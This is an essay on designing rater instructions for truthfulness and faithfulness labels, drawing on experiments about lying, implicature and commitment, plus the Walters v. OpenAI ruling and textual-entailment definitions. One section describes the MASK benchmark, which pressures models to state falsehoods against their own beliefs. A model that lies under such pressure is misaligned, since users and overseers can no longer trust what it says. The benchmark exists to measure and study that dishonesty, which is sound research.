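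Some philosophers look for a position between saying that machines assert things and denying it. Nickel compares a machine to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour: she speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that usually no one is responsible for a general chatbot's output in this way. The comparison works better when an organisation endorses the output, as a hospital would if it published a model's trial summary under its own name. Mallory treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, which Williams and Bayne reject because it treats chatbots like calculators. They prefer the term "proto-assertion", comparing chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day and has some of the abilities that full assertion requires. Marsili argues that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would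 explain why people are inclined both to call them assertions and to deny that they are.

A rater can label truthfulness or faithfulness without settling this debate, because a model's output can be wrong or misleading even if the model asserts nothing, just as a thermometer reading can. The rater needs to judge which propositions a reasonable reader would take the text to present as true, and even a philosopher who thinks the reader is playing make-believe can do that. The labels then describe the text, not the model's state of mind. Finding that a tenth of a model's claims are false doesn't show that it lied, because lying also depends on what the speaker believes.

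The standard also needs to specify what the reasonable reader knows, because a reader who has caught the chatbot inventing court cases will trust it less than a first-time user will.

### When people hold speakers to what they imply

Readers may also hold a writer responsible for things the writer only implied, such as the suggestion that the drug made patients improve. Experiments on lying test this with human speakers. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) used 14 short stories in which a speaker implies something they believe to be false. In one, Robert tries to damage a political rival, Ben, by telling friends that he saw Ben "kissing a woman" in a hotel bar. Robert knows that the woman was Ben's wife. The 185 participants who judged the implied claims rated how strongly they agreed that the speaker had lied. Average ratings were significantly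 above the midpoint of the scale for ten stories, below it for one, and not clearly different from it for three.

An earlier experiment points the other way. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, wrote three versions of each of 15 dialogues, in which the same remark was honest, a plain lie, or true but misleading. In the misleading version of one dialogue, Alex says that Sarah "picked up a hammer and broke a statue", when she had picked up the hammer but kicked the statue over. After they excluded a dialogue that relied on irony, the average lie rating was 1.41 for the honest versions, 3.01 for the misleading ones and 6.18 for the lies. In eight of the 14 remaining dialogues, ratings of the misleading version did not differ significantly from those of the honest one.

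| | Weissman and Terkourafi | Wiegmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What participants judged | "Did Alex lie?" | "Robert lied to his friend." |
| Ends of the 7-point scale | Definitely not a lie / definitely a lie | Completely disagree / completely agree |
| Label on the midpoint | Neither a lie nor not a lie | None |
| People judging each implicature | 20 | 185 |
| Stories with an average above 4 | 4 of 15 | 12 of 14 |
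| Stories the researchers counted as lies | 3 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The last row exaggerates the contrast slightly, because the teams used different tests. Wiegmann and colleagues compared each average with the midpoint. Weissman and Terkourafi counted a story when its misleading version differed significantly from the honest one but not from the lie. The row above uses the same standard for both teams, and the gap is still wide.

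The wording of the question may explain some of it. People tend to agree with survey statements, which would raise the ratings for "Robert lied to his friend". But participants who saw honest versions of these stories firmly rejected the same kind of statement, so this tendency cannot have been strong enough to make every story look like a lie. The stories may matter more, because Robert sets out to hurt someone, whereas Alex has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about the hammer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask both questions about the same stories.

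The implicatures that Weissman and Terkourafi's participants treated as lies involved number words and repeated nouns or verbs. The researchers note that these may not be implicatures, a view some linguists hold about number words.

Wiegmann and colleagues also asked whether the speaker "committed himself" to the false suggestion. Across the 14 stories, average commitment ratings correlated with average lie ratings at 0.87, more closely than ratings of how strongly the speaker suggested it (0.79), how likely the hearers were to believe it (0.68) or whether the statement was "factually false" (0.46). At the level of single vignettes, the correlation between commitment and lying fell to 0.5 but was still the highest of the five measures.

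The difference between the commitment and falsity answers is more useful to evaluators than their correlation. Among participants who answered these questions first, the average commitment rating was above the midpoint in 13 of 14 stories, but the average factual falsity rating was above it in only three. Robert scored 5.80 on commitment and 2.11 on falsity, so people held him to a claim but denied that it made his statement false. If readers treat written summaries the same way, they could hold a writer to the claim "the drug made patients improve" and still call the writer's actual sentence true.

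Of the 185 participants, 42% completely agreed that one speaker had lied and completely disagreed that another had. An instruction to count all implicatures, or none, would therefore override distinctions that many readers make.

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, measured commitment by its consequences instead of asking about it. In one story, a supervisor wants to know why a projector is missing. Adam answers that Louis removed it, and Joe answers only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office. Both misled her, because someone had misplaced the projector and Louis had used another. Participants then chose which colleague they would ask for advice about something else. Across stories of this kind, 30 of 41 chose the person who had only implied the falsehood, as did 35 of 50 in a repeat experiment. When participants chose whom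 to give an unpleasant assignment, the difference was not significant in either experiment. The analysis included only people who had understood the implication, so misunderstanding does not explain their preference for advice from people like Joe.

This result is compatible with the high commitment ratings for Robert. People can hold a speaker to an implication and still think that stating it outright would have been worse. Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, found that speakers lose more trust for false information they communicate explicitly than for false information they imply, even when hearers have to fill in part of the explicit message from context. In deceptive contexts, participants also held speakers more accountable for what Bach calls completion, where the sentence needs the addition to express a full claim, than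 for expansion, where it is already complete. If the same pattern holds for readers who add a cause to "improved after taking the drug", they would be more forgiving about that addition than about a completion.

Hall and Mazzarella also discuss a test from the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn that raters could adapt. A doctor who knows that a patient's son has died tells the patient, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." If asked whether she really knows that the son is fine, the doctor can consistently reply that she never said so. She could not reply that way if she had said, "He's fine." For the drug sentence, a rater could ask, "If a reader challenged the writer to show that the drug worked, could the writer fairly answer, 'I didn't say that'?" Unlike a question about lying, this does not require the rater to guess what a model believes.

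### Hedges, quotations and role-play

Speakers can also lower their commitment openly, by hedging. In another part of the experiment by Mazzarella and colleagues, one speaker said he was sure of something, the other said he thought so but wasn't sure, and both were wrong. Of 37 participants, 27 chose to punish the confident speaker, and 31 preferred to trust the hesitant one in future. The only story that Wiegmann and colleagues' participants clearly declined to call a lie (average rating 3.14) also involved a hedge. The speaker says she "believes" something, which suggests that she doesn't know it.

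These experiments concern human speakers, so their percentages may not carry over to language models. "I'm not certain" is informative when it comes from a colleague who rarely sounds unsure, but if a model attaches it to most of its answers, regular users may learn to ignore it.

Raters need to record how strongly an output asserts a claim as well as what the claim is. Suppose a trial report describes one case of kidney damage and says that the drug might be responsible. The report supports "The drug may cause kidney damage" but not "The drug causes kidney damage". Raters who ignore hedges would wrongly penalise the first sentence. But if they accept any hedged statement, a model could avoid every penalty by adding "may". One solution is for raters to mark whether the output presents each claim as certain, likely or possible, then judge whether the evidence justifies that degree of confidence.

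An output can report a claim without endorsing it. "According to the manufacturer, the drug cures arthritis" asserts only that the manufacturer said so, which may be true even if the drug is useless. If the output continues "so patients should switch to it", the recommendation relies on the manufacturer's claim, and a reasonable reader would take the output to endorse that claim too. Raters should then judge both the attribution and the claim.

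For fiction, the user's request usually shows whether the output asserted anything. Weissman and Terkourafi describe Jennifer Saul's requirement that a liar believe she is in a "warranting context", one in which she promises or guarantees, openly or implicitly, that what she says is true. Acting and joke-telling are not warranting contexts. A rater therefore needs to see the prompt, because a paragraph from a requested short story can look exactly like a false answer. Cases are harder when the prompt gives the model a role but the text could still deceive someone outside the conversation.

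### What counts as a statement in MASK

Such cases are common in the MASK benchmark, which is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but not dishonest.

Each test starts from a fixed proposition with a gap to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to assert something false. The researchers then use neutral prompts to ask for the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. An automated judge determines how each response fills the gap, and a program compares the results. The researchers chose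 this method because asking a judge directly whether the response matched the belief proved unreliable.

The judge therefore has to decide whether a response asserts anything definite. Its instructions count "all scientific evidence indicates" as a clear answer, but not "some people say". If a model avoids a clear answer under pressure, the researchers record the response as evasive, not as a lie. This rule works well enough for the two extremes, but a response such as "the rate was probably below 5%" would still require judgement. The benchmark also covers only explicit falsehoods, so it would exclude Robert's remark about the kiss, even though most people thought he had lied.

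The researchers tried to build intent into the prompts rather than test for it in each response. They chose situations in which the output could plausibly mislead someone, and avoided obvious role-play and fiction. According to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some of the six types of prompt ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to produce disinformation on request. The user may then know that the text is false. A press officer who drafts a false statement for her employer helps to deceive the public, but she has not lied to the employer. A single lying rate combines this kind of ghostwriting with false answers to a user's own question.

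To check the automated steps, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and calculated the final lying measure from their own labels. The automated result agreed in 86.4% of cases, all but about 20, with a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 92%. This figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how often the judge misread what a response asserted or how often it misread the model's belief. Because the research team did the labelling, the agreement shows that the judge followed the team's rules fairly well, but not that ordinary readers would label the examples the same way.

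After removing the pressure, the team also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier responses had been truthful. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labeled clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This agreement supports the comparison between statement and belief, but again provides little evidence of how a reader would have interpreted the original text.

### Disclaimers and *Walters v. OpenAI*

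In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court had to decide how a reader would take a false output from ChatGPT. In 2023, the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but produced a summary after further requests. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) recounts that the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters, a radio host, had nothing to do with that lawsuit. Riehl found the error within about an hour and a half and never published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

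Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent grounds for Judge Tracie Cason's ruling for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Under Georgia law, as Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a plaintiff must show that people could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him. The first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not access the link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. He had also seen repeated disclaimers about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", as the order puts it.

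This reasoning conflates whether an output presents something as fact with whether a reader would believe it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a passage saying that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output was stating facts "without attempting to verify it". But people also check statements by colleagues they don't trust, and those colleagues have still made assertions. Riehl's doubts may be good grounds for saying that the output did not harm Walters's reputation with him, but they are weaker grounds for saying that a summary of a legal complaint did not present itself as a summary of what the complaint alleged.

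Before adopting the ruling's standard, raters should decide whether their intended reader resembles Riehl, who already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. A first-time user who saw only the finished summary might reasonably take it as fact, and the court did not have to decide that situation.

General and specific warnings should also be treated differently. OpenAI's terms of service, which AEI quotes, state that output "may not always be accurate". That sentence applies equally to every true and false answer, so if it were enough to cancel an assertion, ChatGPT could never assert anything. The warning that ChatGPT could not open the link, by contrast, gives the reader a reason to doubt this particular summary. Raters should see that warning along with the summary, because the final paragraph alone sounds more confident than the full output Riehl received.

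## How the question changes what people count as said

An instruction such as "judge only what the words mean" works only if raters can follow it. Since the 1990s, psychologists and linguists have tested whether people can do this, usually by showing them a short remark and asking what the speaker said or whether the remark is true. People's answers vary with the wording of the question, the options offered and whether they can look back at the remark.

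### Choosing a paraphrase

In *Pragmatics in Understanding What Is Said* (1997), Raymond Gibbs and Jessica Moise gave people sentences such as "Jane has three children" and asked them to pick the paraphrase that best reflected what the sentence said. Participants preferred "exactly three" to "at least three", although on the strictest theories the words say only "at least three". Gibbs and Moise concluded that people distinguish what a speaker says from what the speaker implies, but count some information from the context as said, much as relevance theorists do.

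However, as Bach pointed out, the strict paraphrase, "at least three", can suggest that the true number is higher. Participants may have rejected it for that reason, regardless of what they thought a speaker says by using "three".

Nicolle and Clark (1999), in *Experimental pragmatics and what is said*, tried to repeat some of these experiments and got different results. Under certain conditions, their participants chose an implicature as the best paraphrase of what the speaker had said. Nicolle and Clark suggest that people choose whichever option comes closest to conveying everything the original did. If so, the answer depends on which options the experimenter supplies. Raters choosing a paraphrase of the drug sentence might well pick "The drug worked", which is further from the literal wording than "At least one patient improved" but closer to the likely point of the summary.

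Liedtke's *The impact of literal meaning on what-is-said*, a study with German examples, found that people were more inclined to count a proposition as said when it was close to the literal meaning of the utterance.

### Judging as Literal Lucy

The most direct test of instructions is in *A Novel Experimental Paradigm for Distinguishing Between What Is Said and What Is Implicated*, by Ryan Doran, Gregory Ward and colleagues (2012). Participants, who were given no paraphrases, judged whether a written sentence was true when its literal meaning was true but its implicature was false. A comparable case is reading "Some patients improved" while knowing that all forty did. Anyone who calls that sentence false is counting "not all" towards whether it is true. Researchers call the share of such answers the implicature rate.

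Doran and colleagues trained their participants first, then gave different groups different instructions.

| Condition | What participants had to do | Implicature rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Judge whether the sentence is true | Highest |
| Literal | Judge it by its literal meaning | Significantly lower than baseline |
| Literal Lucy | Judge it as Lucy would, a character who takes everything literally | Significantly lower than in the literal condition |

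Doran and colleagues concluded that people can separate an implicature from the part of the meaning that makes a sentence true or false, and that clear criteria and a third-person perspective help them do it. People in the baseline group had some training and were answering a question about truth, yet they counted more implicatures than the other two groups did. This result matters just as much to an evaluator, because asking whether a sentence was true was not enough to make people ignore what it suggests.

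Lucy may have helped more than the word "literal" because a description of someone who takes everything literally gives participants behaviour to copy. With only the word, a participant who has understood "not all" may feel that the sentence literally said so. Lucy may also have helped because participants could report that she would accept the sentence while still thinking it misleading themselves. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, since describing Lucy both clarifies the criterion and changes the perspective. To find out which matters, researchers could add a condition that defines "literal" in detail without using a character.

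The design resembles labelling more than most of the other experiments do, because the participants had training and saw the sentence and the question on the same page. An evaluator who wants strict labels could add a character like Lucy to the guidelines, perhaps a proofreader who ignores anything a sentence only implies. Raters would still need to know how she would interpret "Everyone improved", since a literal-minded person might take it to mean everyone in the world.

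### Truth, belief and fitness to assert

Doran and colleagues also found that implicature rates differed by type. Douven and Krzyżanowska (2019), in *The Semantics-Pragmatics Interface*, examined six types and also varied the question. They wrote 24 sentences that standard theories count as true but misleading, and mixed them with 43 others. The 290 people in their analysis each judged all the sentences as true or false, as believable or unbelievable, or as assertable or unassertable. The table gives the share of positive answers, averaged over the four sentences of each type.

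| Type of implicature | One of the four sentences | True | Believable | Assertable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Some roses are flowers. | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| Adjective of degree | Bill Gates is relatively rich. | 75% | 71% | 73% |
| Ranked category | In the UK, people over the age of 85 have the right to retire. | 77% | 81% | 72% |
| Number | President Obama has one daughter. | 32% | 38% | 40% |
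| Order of events | Princess Diana died in a car accident and she divorced Prince Charles. | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| Conventional | Although Obama won a second term as president, dolphins are mammals. | 50% | 50% | 39% |

The "true" column is not well above the "assertable" column, although it should be if people distinguish a sentence's truth from its fitness to be asserted. No difference between the questions was significant for any type. Sentences that many people called true were also called assertable by many others, with a correlation above 0.91. Douven and Krzyżanowska conclude that ordinary people don't reliably distinguish truth, believability and assertability, so theorists cannot settle what a sentence says by consulting these judgements.

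A second experiment, with 298 people and 7-point scales, produced nearly the same pattern, except that quantifier sentences scored 5.34 for believability but only 4.48 for truth and 4.66 for assertability. Douven and Krzyżanowska treated this as a fluke, because believing something means believing that it is true. A simpler explanation is that "believable" can mean "plausible" in everyday English, and a person can find a statement plausible without being ready to call it true.

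These experiments are compatible with the Lucy result. Each participant answered only one kind of question, and the experimenters did not explain how truth and assertability might differ. Few people use the word "assertable", so some participants may have taken it to mean "true". The experiments therefore show that people don't draw the distinction unprompted, while Doran and colleagues tested whether people could draw it when told to.

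The type of sentence affected participants' answers far more than the question did. When asked about truth, they accepted the number sentences about a third of the time and the sentences with events in the wrong order about three quarters of the time. Douven and Krzyżanowska say that numbers, quantifiers, adjectives and ranked categories fell in exactly the order that Doran's team reported in 2009, although the abstract of the earlier paper also separates adjectives from ranked categories. If the same holds for raters, they will reject "Four patients had a rash" (when five did) much more often than a sentence that puts a patient's headaches in the wrong place in the order of events. The average effect of an instruction will then depend on how many numbers, lists and sequences the outputs contain.

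Douven and Krzyżanowska also looked at whether people generally fall into two groups, those who judge the words and those who count what the words suggest. An earlier study of brain activity, by Spychalska, Kontinen and Werning (2016), had found an almost even split on sentences with "some". On Douven and Krzyżanowska's two "some" sentences, 33 of 95 people called both true, 32 called both false and 30 gave mixed answers. Across all 24 sentences, though, 38 people answered "true" at least 70% of the time, 3 answered "false" that often, and 54 were in between. An evaluator therefore could not use "some" sentences to find strict raters and assume that they would treat number words the same way.

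### Accepting a conclusion and holding the speaker to it

Sternau, Ariel and colleagues (2015), in *Levels of interpretation*, asked two questions about similar short dialogues. In one dialogue, a student asks a professor for a meeting. The professor agrees but adds, depending on the version, that the meeting will be short, that "it's going to be short", that she doesn't have much time now, or that she wishes they could have sat down for a long meeting. The 72 participants, all native Hebrew speakers, decided as quickly and accurately as they could whether the statement "According to the Professor, the meeting will be short" was true.

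In the second experiment, 48 other people rated how easily the speaker could deny having said the conclusion, from 1 (hard) to 7 (easy).

| How the speaker conveyed the conclusion | Answered "true" | Average deniability |
|---|---|---|
| In the same words | 94% | 1.83 |
| With a gap to fill from context (explicature) | 94% | 2.04 |
| By strong implicature | 80% | 3.21 |
| By weak implicature | 60% | 4.39 |

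When the question was about truth, people accepted most of what the speaker implied. Their answers to the question about denial were more graded, similar to those on the "I didn't say that" test for commitment. In one dialogue, Michal is asked about a man she likes and answers that when she phoned, "some kid picked up the phone". The averages suggest that many people would accept that, according to Michal, the man is married, but would also let her deny having said so.

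The difference between the first two rows is weak evidence for Sternau and colleagues' view that bare linguistic meaning is a separate level in people's minds. The first experiment found no difference, and in the second the difference was significant across dialogues but only marginally significant across participants (p = 0.08). In the sample dialogues, the two rows differ only by a pronoun, such as "it" for the meeting or "he" for the man. Even Grice includes the reference of a pronoun in what is said, so these examples don't test the disputed additions, such as "because of the drug". Preliminary work that Sternau and colleagues mention comes closer to testing them. It found that people consider additions such as the order of events conveyed by "and" easier to deny than completed fragments and resolved references.

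The first experiment bears directly on faithfulness labels, because Rashkin and colleagues' "according to the news article" test uses almost the same wording. In Sternau and colleagues' dialogues, people accepted an "according to" sentence 60% of the time even when the speaker had only weakly implied its content. Raters may likewise accept a claim in an output when the source only suggests it. For example, if a trial report mentions that a nurse kept tissues beside every bed, some raters would accept a summary that says patients cried. Guidelines therefore need to cover how to read the source as well as the output.

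### Adding answer options

The answer options matter even when the question stays the same. In *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019) had 200 people judge a blindfolded character's guesses about cards that showed one or two animals. If a card shows a cat and a dog, "There is a cat" is true but suggests that the cat is alone, and "There is a cat or a dog" is true but suggests that only one of them is there. One group could answer "wrong" or "right", another could also answer "neither", and two more had four or five options, including "kinda wrong" and "kinda right".

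| Bob's guess about a card with a cat and a dog | "Wrong", two options | "Wrong", three options | "Wrong" or "neither", three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | 14% | 8% | 20% |
| There is a cat or a dog | 38% | 23% | 34% |

With two response options, researchers usually count each "wrong" as an implicature that the participant has drawn. With three, they must also decide whether to count "neither". For the "or" sentence, adding the third option lowers the implicature rate from 38% to 23% if only "wrong" counts, and to 34% if "neither" counts too. Jasbi and colleagues call the first rule the strong link and the second the weak link, although a worked example in their introduction switches the two. Someone comparing implicature rates from two experiments would need to know the response options and the counting rule used in each.

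Extra options also changed how people judged plainly false sentences. When Bob guessed "There is a cat and a dog" and the card showed one animal, nearly everyone with two or three options answered "wrong", but with four options only 46% of answers were "wrong". Having four options let people give credit for the correct half of the guess. A "partly supported" option may have the same effect on labels for an output that gets one of two facts right.

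In *Pragmatic tolerance*, Katsos and Bishop explain why two options are poorly suited to judging a true sentence that gives too little information. People can reasonably accept it because it is true or reject it because it could have been more informative. In their experiment, as Jasbi and colleagues describe it, children gave a puppet a small, big or huge strawberry depending on how well it had spoken. The children gave smaller strawberries for true but uninformative remarks, even at ages when yes-or-no tasks had made children seem unaware of the problem.

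This also makes a label weaker evidence of how the rater interpreted the sentence. A rater who marks "Some patients improved" as unsupported may never have thought "not all of them"; she may simply consider it a poor description of a trial in which everyone improved. In experiments where people judged a sentence against a picture and then chose between two paraphrases of it, those who rejected a weak "some" sentence did so without explicitly considering "some but not all".

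### Careful attention and access to the words

Many guidelines tell raters to read carefully and consider exactly what a text says. An experiment disguised as a word-recognition task suggests that this advice may do little to make raters interpret text more literally. Participants listened to recordings and pressed a key to show whether each was a real word. A third of the way through, a friendly guide called Sarah told them, "I'm not suggesting that you're responding too slowly," and that it was important to give the first answer that came to mind. A few minutes later, participants rated how far they agreed that Sarah had said they were responding too slowly, although she had literally denied even suggesting it.

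The experimenters had told some of the 407 participants at the start to pay very careful attention because they would have to report exactly what Sarah said, and repeated this just before the final questions. Of these participants, 56% agreed that Sarah had said they were too slow, compared with 57.5% of the others. Apparently, most participants thought an exact report of what Sarah said should include what she had implied.

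A written transcript made much more difference. Among people who could see Sarah's words while answering, 49.5% agreed that she had called them slow, compared with 64.9% of those who couldn't. A second experiment with new participants gave similar figures, 53.4% and 65.9%. Replaying the recording may have a similar effect. When participants could replay it, 54.4% of those who replayed it agreed, compared with 71.9% of those who didn't, although those who chose to replay it may differ from the rest in other ways.

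Unlike Doran and colleagues' instruction, the careful-attention instruction never mentioned literal meaning. It also concerned a different type of implicature, and a distracting task separated the remark from the question. Still, it seems fairly clear that an evaluator who wants literal judgements should ask for them explicitly, preferably with examples, because asking raters only to be careful or exact may not change the standard they apply.

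### Whether instructions reveal a distinction or create one

Doran and colleagues' results have two possible interpretations. Ordinary speakers may already have a stable sense of the difference between saying and suggesting, which the right instruction lets them report. Or the instruction may give them a new rule to follow.

The best evidence for a stable competence comes from cases in which nobody told people to be literal. Sternau and colleagues did not teach their participants a theory of meaning, yet they rated conclusions as steadily more deniable the further these were from the speaker's words. Sarah's listeners became less willing to say that she had called them slow once they could see her sentence. People evidently notice the difference between the words and the message, and sometimes use it without prompting. Participants could hardly have judged as Lucy would without some sense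 of that difference.

Other results fit better with the idea that the question gives people a new task. If a settled boundary guided ordinary answers, asking people to report exactly what Sarah said should have revealed it, but agreement barely changed. Douven and Krzyżanowska's participants should also have separated truth from assertability, but they didn't. Nicolle and Clark's participants' choices are also hard to explain if people have a firm notion of what is said and consult it when asked. The high correlations between Douven and Krzyżanowska's three questions do show something stable, but it is a mixture of truth and suggestion, which a strict theory of saying is meant to separate.

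People can predict Lucy's judgments without sharing her idea of what counts as said, just as an atheist can predict what a bishop would call a sin. One test would be to add a second character, Causal Carol, who assumes that whatever happens after a treatment happened because of it. If participants judge as consistently when playing Carol as when playing Lucy, their success with Lucy shows that they are good at adopting a standard, but is little evidence that they already held hers. Another test would use sentences on which the theories disagree, such as "Everyone improved" or "Pain scores fell by 20 points" for a fall of 19.6. People with a shared sense of literal meaning should agree about these even if the training never mentioned omitted groups or rounding.

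Until someone runs such tests, the evidence best supports a modest version of the first interpretation and much of the second. People can distinguish what the words literally say from what the speaker means, but everyday questions about what is "said" or "true" don't require them to, and where they draw the line in difficult cases depends on the instruction. That is enough for an evaluator who wants raters to apply a standard consistently, but the share of claims that raters call unsupported will depend partly on the choices of whoever wrote the instruction.

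### From short dialogues to long outputs

In most of these experiments, researchers used sentences they had designed to be literally true but suggest something false. Such sentences may be uncommon in a model's output, so a large change in the implicature rate can change few labels. Suppose that 3% of an output's sentences are of this kind, and that a Lucy-style instruction lowers the implicature rate on them from 50% to 20%. The instruction would then change the label on about 0.9% of all sentences. That could still matter when two models are close, but raters might easily make more errors than that by overlooking passages in a long source.

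Long outputs also provide context that the experiments lacked. "Some patients improved" may come just before a table that shows 40 out of 40, which cancels the suggestion "not all", or after a paragraph about how the drug works, which strengthens the suggestion "because of the drug". Everyone who reads a short dialogue sees the same few lines before answering, but raters of a long output may remember different amounts of it when they reach the sentence, and so may take the sentence to suggest different things.

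The transcript result matters here because raters usually have the output in front of them, while a patient who read a summary yesterday remembers only the gist. If readers remember the implied message but forget the wording, as may have happened with Sarah's remark, labels from raters who can reread the text will understate how many readers end up with a false belief. The effect may be smaller for the drug sentence. Sarah's words contradicted what she implied, so seeing them again gave people a reason to change their answer, whereas "after taking the drug" is compatible with "because of the drug". An evaluator could check by asking one group of readers what they learned from a summary while they can still see it, and another group after they have put it away.

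Results from current benchmarks still depend on which question raters are asked. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of how well models understand implied meaning, had 20 students answer multiple-choice questions such as what a speaker was trying to convey. It told them to go by their "first, natural interpretation" and not to overthink. That suits a test of implied meaning, but the same students might have chosen differently if asked to judge as the literal-minded Lucy, so their answers can't show what people would accept as literally true.

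The wording of the question may affect models in a similar way. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) hypothesizes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, will reject an implied reading more often after this reasoning if the prompt asks whether the reading is true. If the prompt asks what the speaker meant, the hypothesis predicts no such increase for implied readings that depend on the particular conversation. If this is correct, an automated judge asked about truth could disagree with people asked about meaning, even if both would have given the same answers to the same question.

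## Writing instructions for truthfulness and faithfulness labels

Anyone who writes instructions for raters must choose between defining what counts as part of an output's claims and relying on raters' everyday judgment. A definition can give every rater the same reading to judge, but it may force them to accept or reject sentences in ways that no ordinary reader would. Raters can use their everyday judgment without training, but their judgments differ. Computational linguists argued about this choice in 2005 and 2006, while building early shared tests of whether a computer can work out what follows from a text.

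### The dispute over textual inference

In those tests, the PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, raters read a short text and a sentence and decided whether the sentence followed from the text. A faithfulness label records almost the same judgement, with the source as the text and the output's claim as the sentence.

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, asked whether the task of textual inference could be defined. They accepted ambitious inferences. For example, they wanted a system to extract that Jorma Ollila was Nokia's chief executive from a sentence saying that he joined the company, held several management posts and then took the helm. But they were concerned that the test data mixed what the words entail with what a writer only suggests and what readers add from general knowledge, and they wanted the people who built the tests to keep these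 apart.

Christopher Manning disagreed in a reply titled "Local Textual Inference: It's Hard to Circumscribe, But You Know It When You See It". *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk from the same year, describes the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. On this view, the test should measure what ordinary people conclude, so raters need little theory.

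Zaenen's group responded with "Circumscribing Is Not Excluding". As the title suggests, marking an inference as a suggestion or as common sense does not remove it from the data. That seems right in principle, because separate labels let an evaluator choose whether to count suggestions, which the single label "follows" does not allow. But Manning's position is stronger in practice, because finer distinctions help only if raters can apply them consistently.

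The most widely cited definition, which is close to Manning's view, says that a text entails a sentence if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most probably true", where T is the text and H the sentence. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues call such definitions the cornerstone of raters' instructions, and show why a purely logical definition would work badly for raters. Under a logical definition, a source supports a claim if the source can't be true while the claim is false. A source that contradicts itself can never be true, so it would support every claim. For example, a trial report with one inconsistent pair of figures would support anything a summary said about it. The same definition would reject "There are Algerians in France" as a summary of "There are Algerians in Paris", because Paris could in principle come to belong to another country.

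The definition based on what people infer avoids these results, but it also counts implicatures. A typical reader infers from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some passengers died. Korman and colleagues count this as a textual entailment, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had survived. A rater who applied this standard would read "Some patients improved after taking the drug" as also claiming that not all of them did, and would mark it as contradicted by a report that everyone improved.

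Korman and colleagues then revise the definition so that the inference must start from the proposition the text expresses. Typical readers of "Lions are dangerous" could infer that they are reading something, and typical readers of "All your base are belong to us" infer that the writer is not a native speaker of English, but neither text entails what its readers infer. Their final version also replaces what a reader "would infer" with what a reader "would be justified in inferring".

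That last change can alter a label. For example, a report might describe a drug trial with no placebo group, in which all 40 patients recovered from a cold. Many people would infer that the drug worked, although colds go away by themselves. If that inference were typical, the report would support "The drug cured the patients" under the older definition but not under the revised one, because the inference isn't justified. But raters may disagree about which inferences are justified, so an instruction that mentions justified inferences has to specify whose standards apply, perhaps those of a doctor reading the report.

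### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, which includes an experiment on labelling tweets. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply the guideline's single standard even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own judgements, and the variation between them is part of the result. Röttger and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a dataset should explicitly choose one approach, because each serves a different purpose.

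The choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling affects how evaluators correct and select raters. Correcting a rater's mistakes makes sense when the guideline prescribes an answer, but in descriptive labelling it would replace the rater's judgement with the evaluator's. A prescriptive project can employ a few people who learn the rules well, while a descriptive project needs people who resemble the output's intended readers, and enough of them to estimate what share of those readers would choose each label.

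Many faithfulness guidelines prescribe a standard for some cases and tell raters to use their judgement for the rest. This is hard to avoid because no guideline can foresee every sentence. But if the guideline doesn't cover how to read "some" and "after", the labels on the drug sentence are descriptive, even though the evaluator treats them as prescriptive. The evaluator may then attribute disagreement between raters to carelessness, when each rater was doing what the instructions allowed.

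### Attributable to Identified Sources

Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the framework behind Rashkin and colleagues' two-stage test, is a detailed prescriptive guideline. The version they published in 2023 formally defines what raters should compare with the source.

A rater can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and at what time. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to the sentence's explicature, a term they take from relevance theory. For a sentence *x* in a context *c*, which consists of the earlier conversation and the time, they write the explicatures as *E*(*c*, *x*). Each one must meet two conditions:

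1. Someone who has not seen the earlier conversation can understand it.
2. It is true in exactly the same circumstances as *x* is in *c*.

In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, the explicature of "He was 25 years old" is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. If it is unclear what would make a sentence true, its explicature, *E*(*c*, *x*), is NULL and the sentence counts as uninterpretable.

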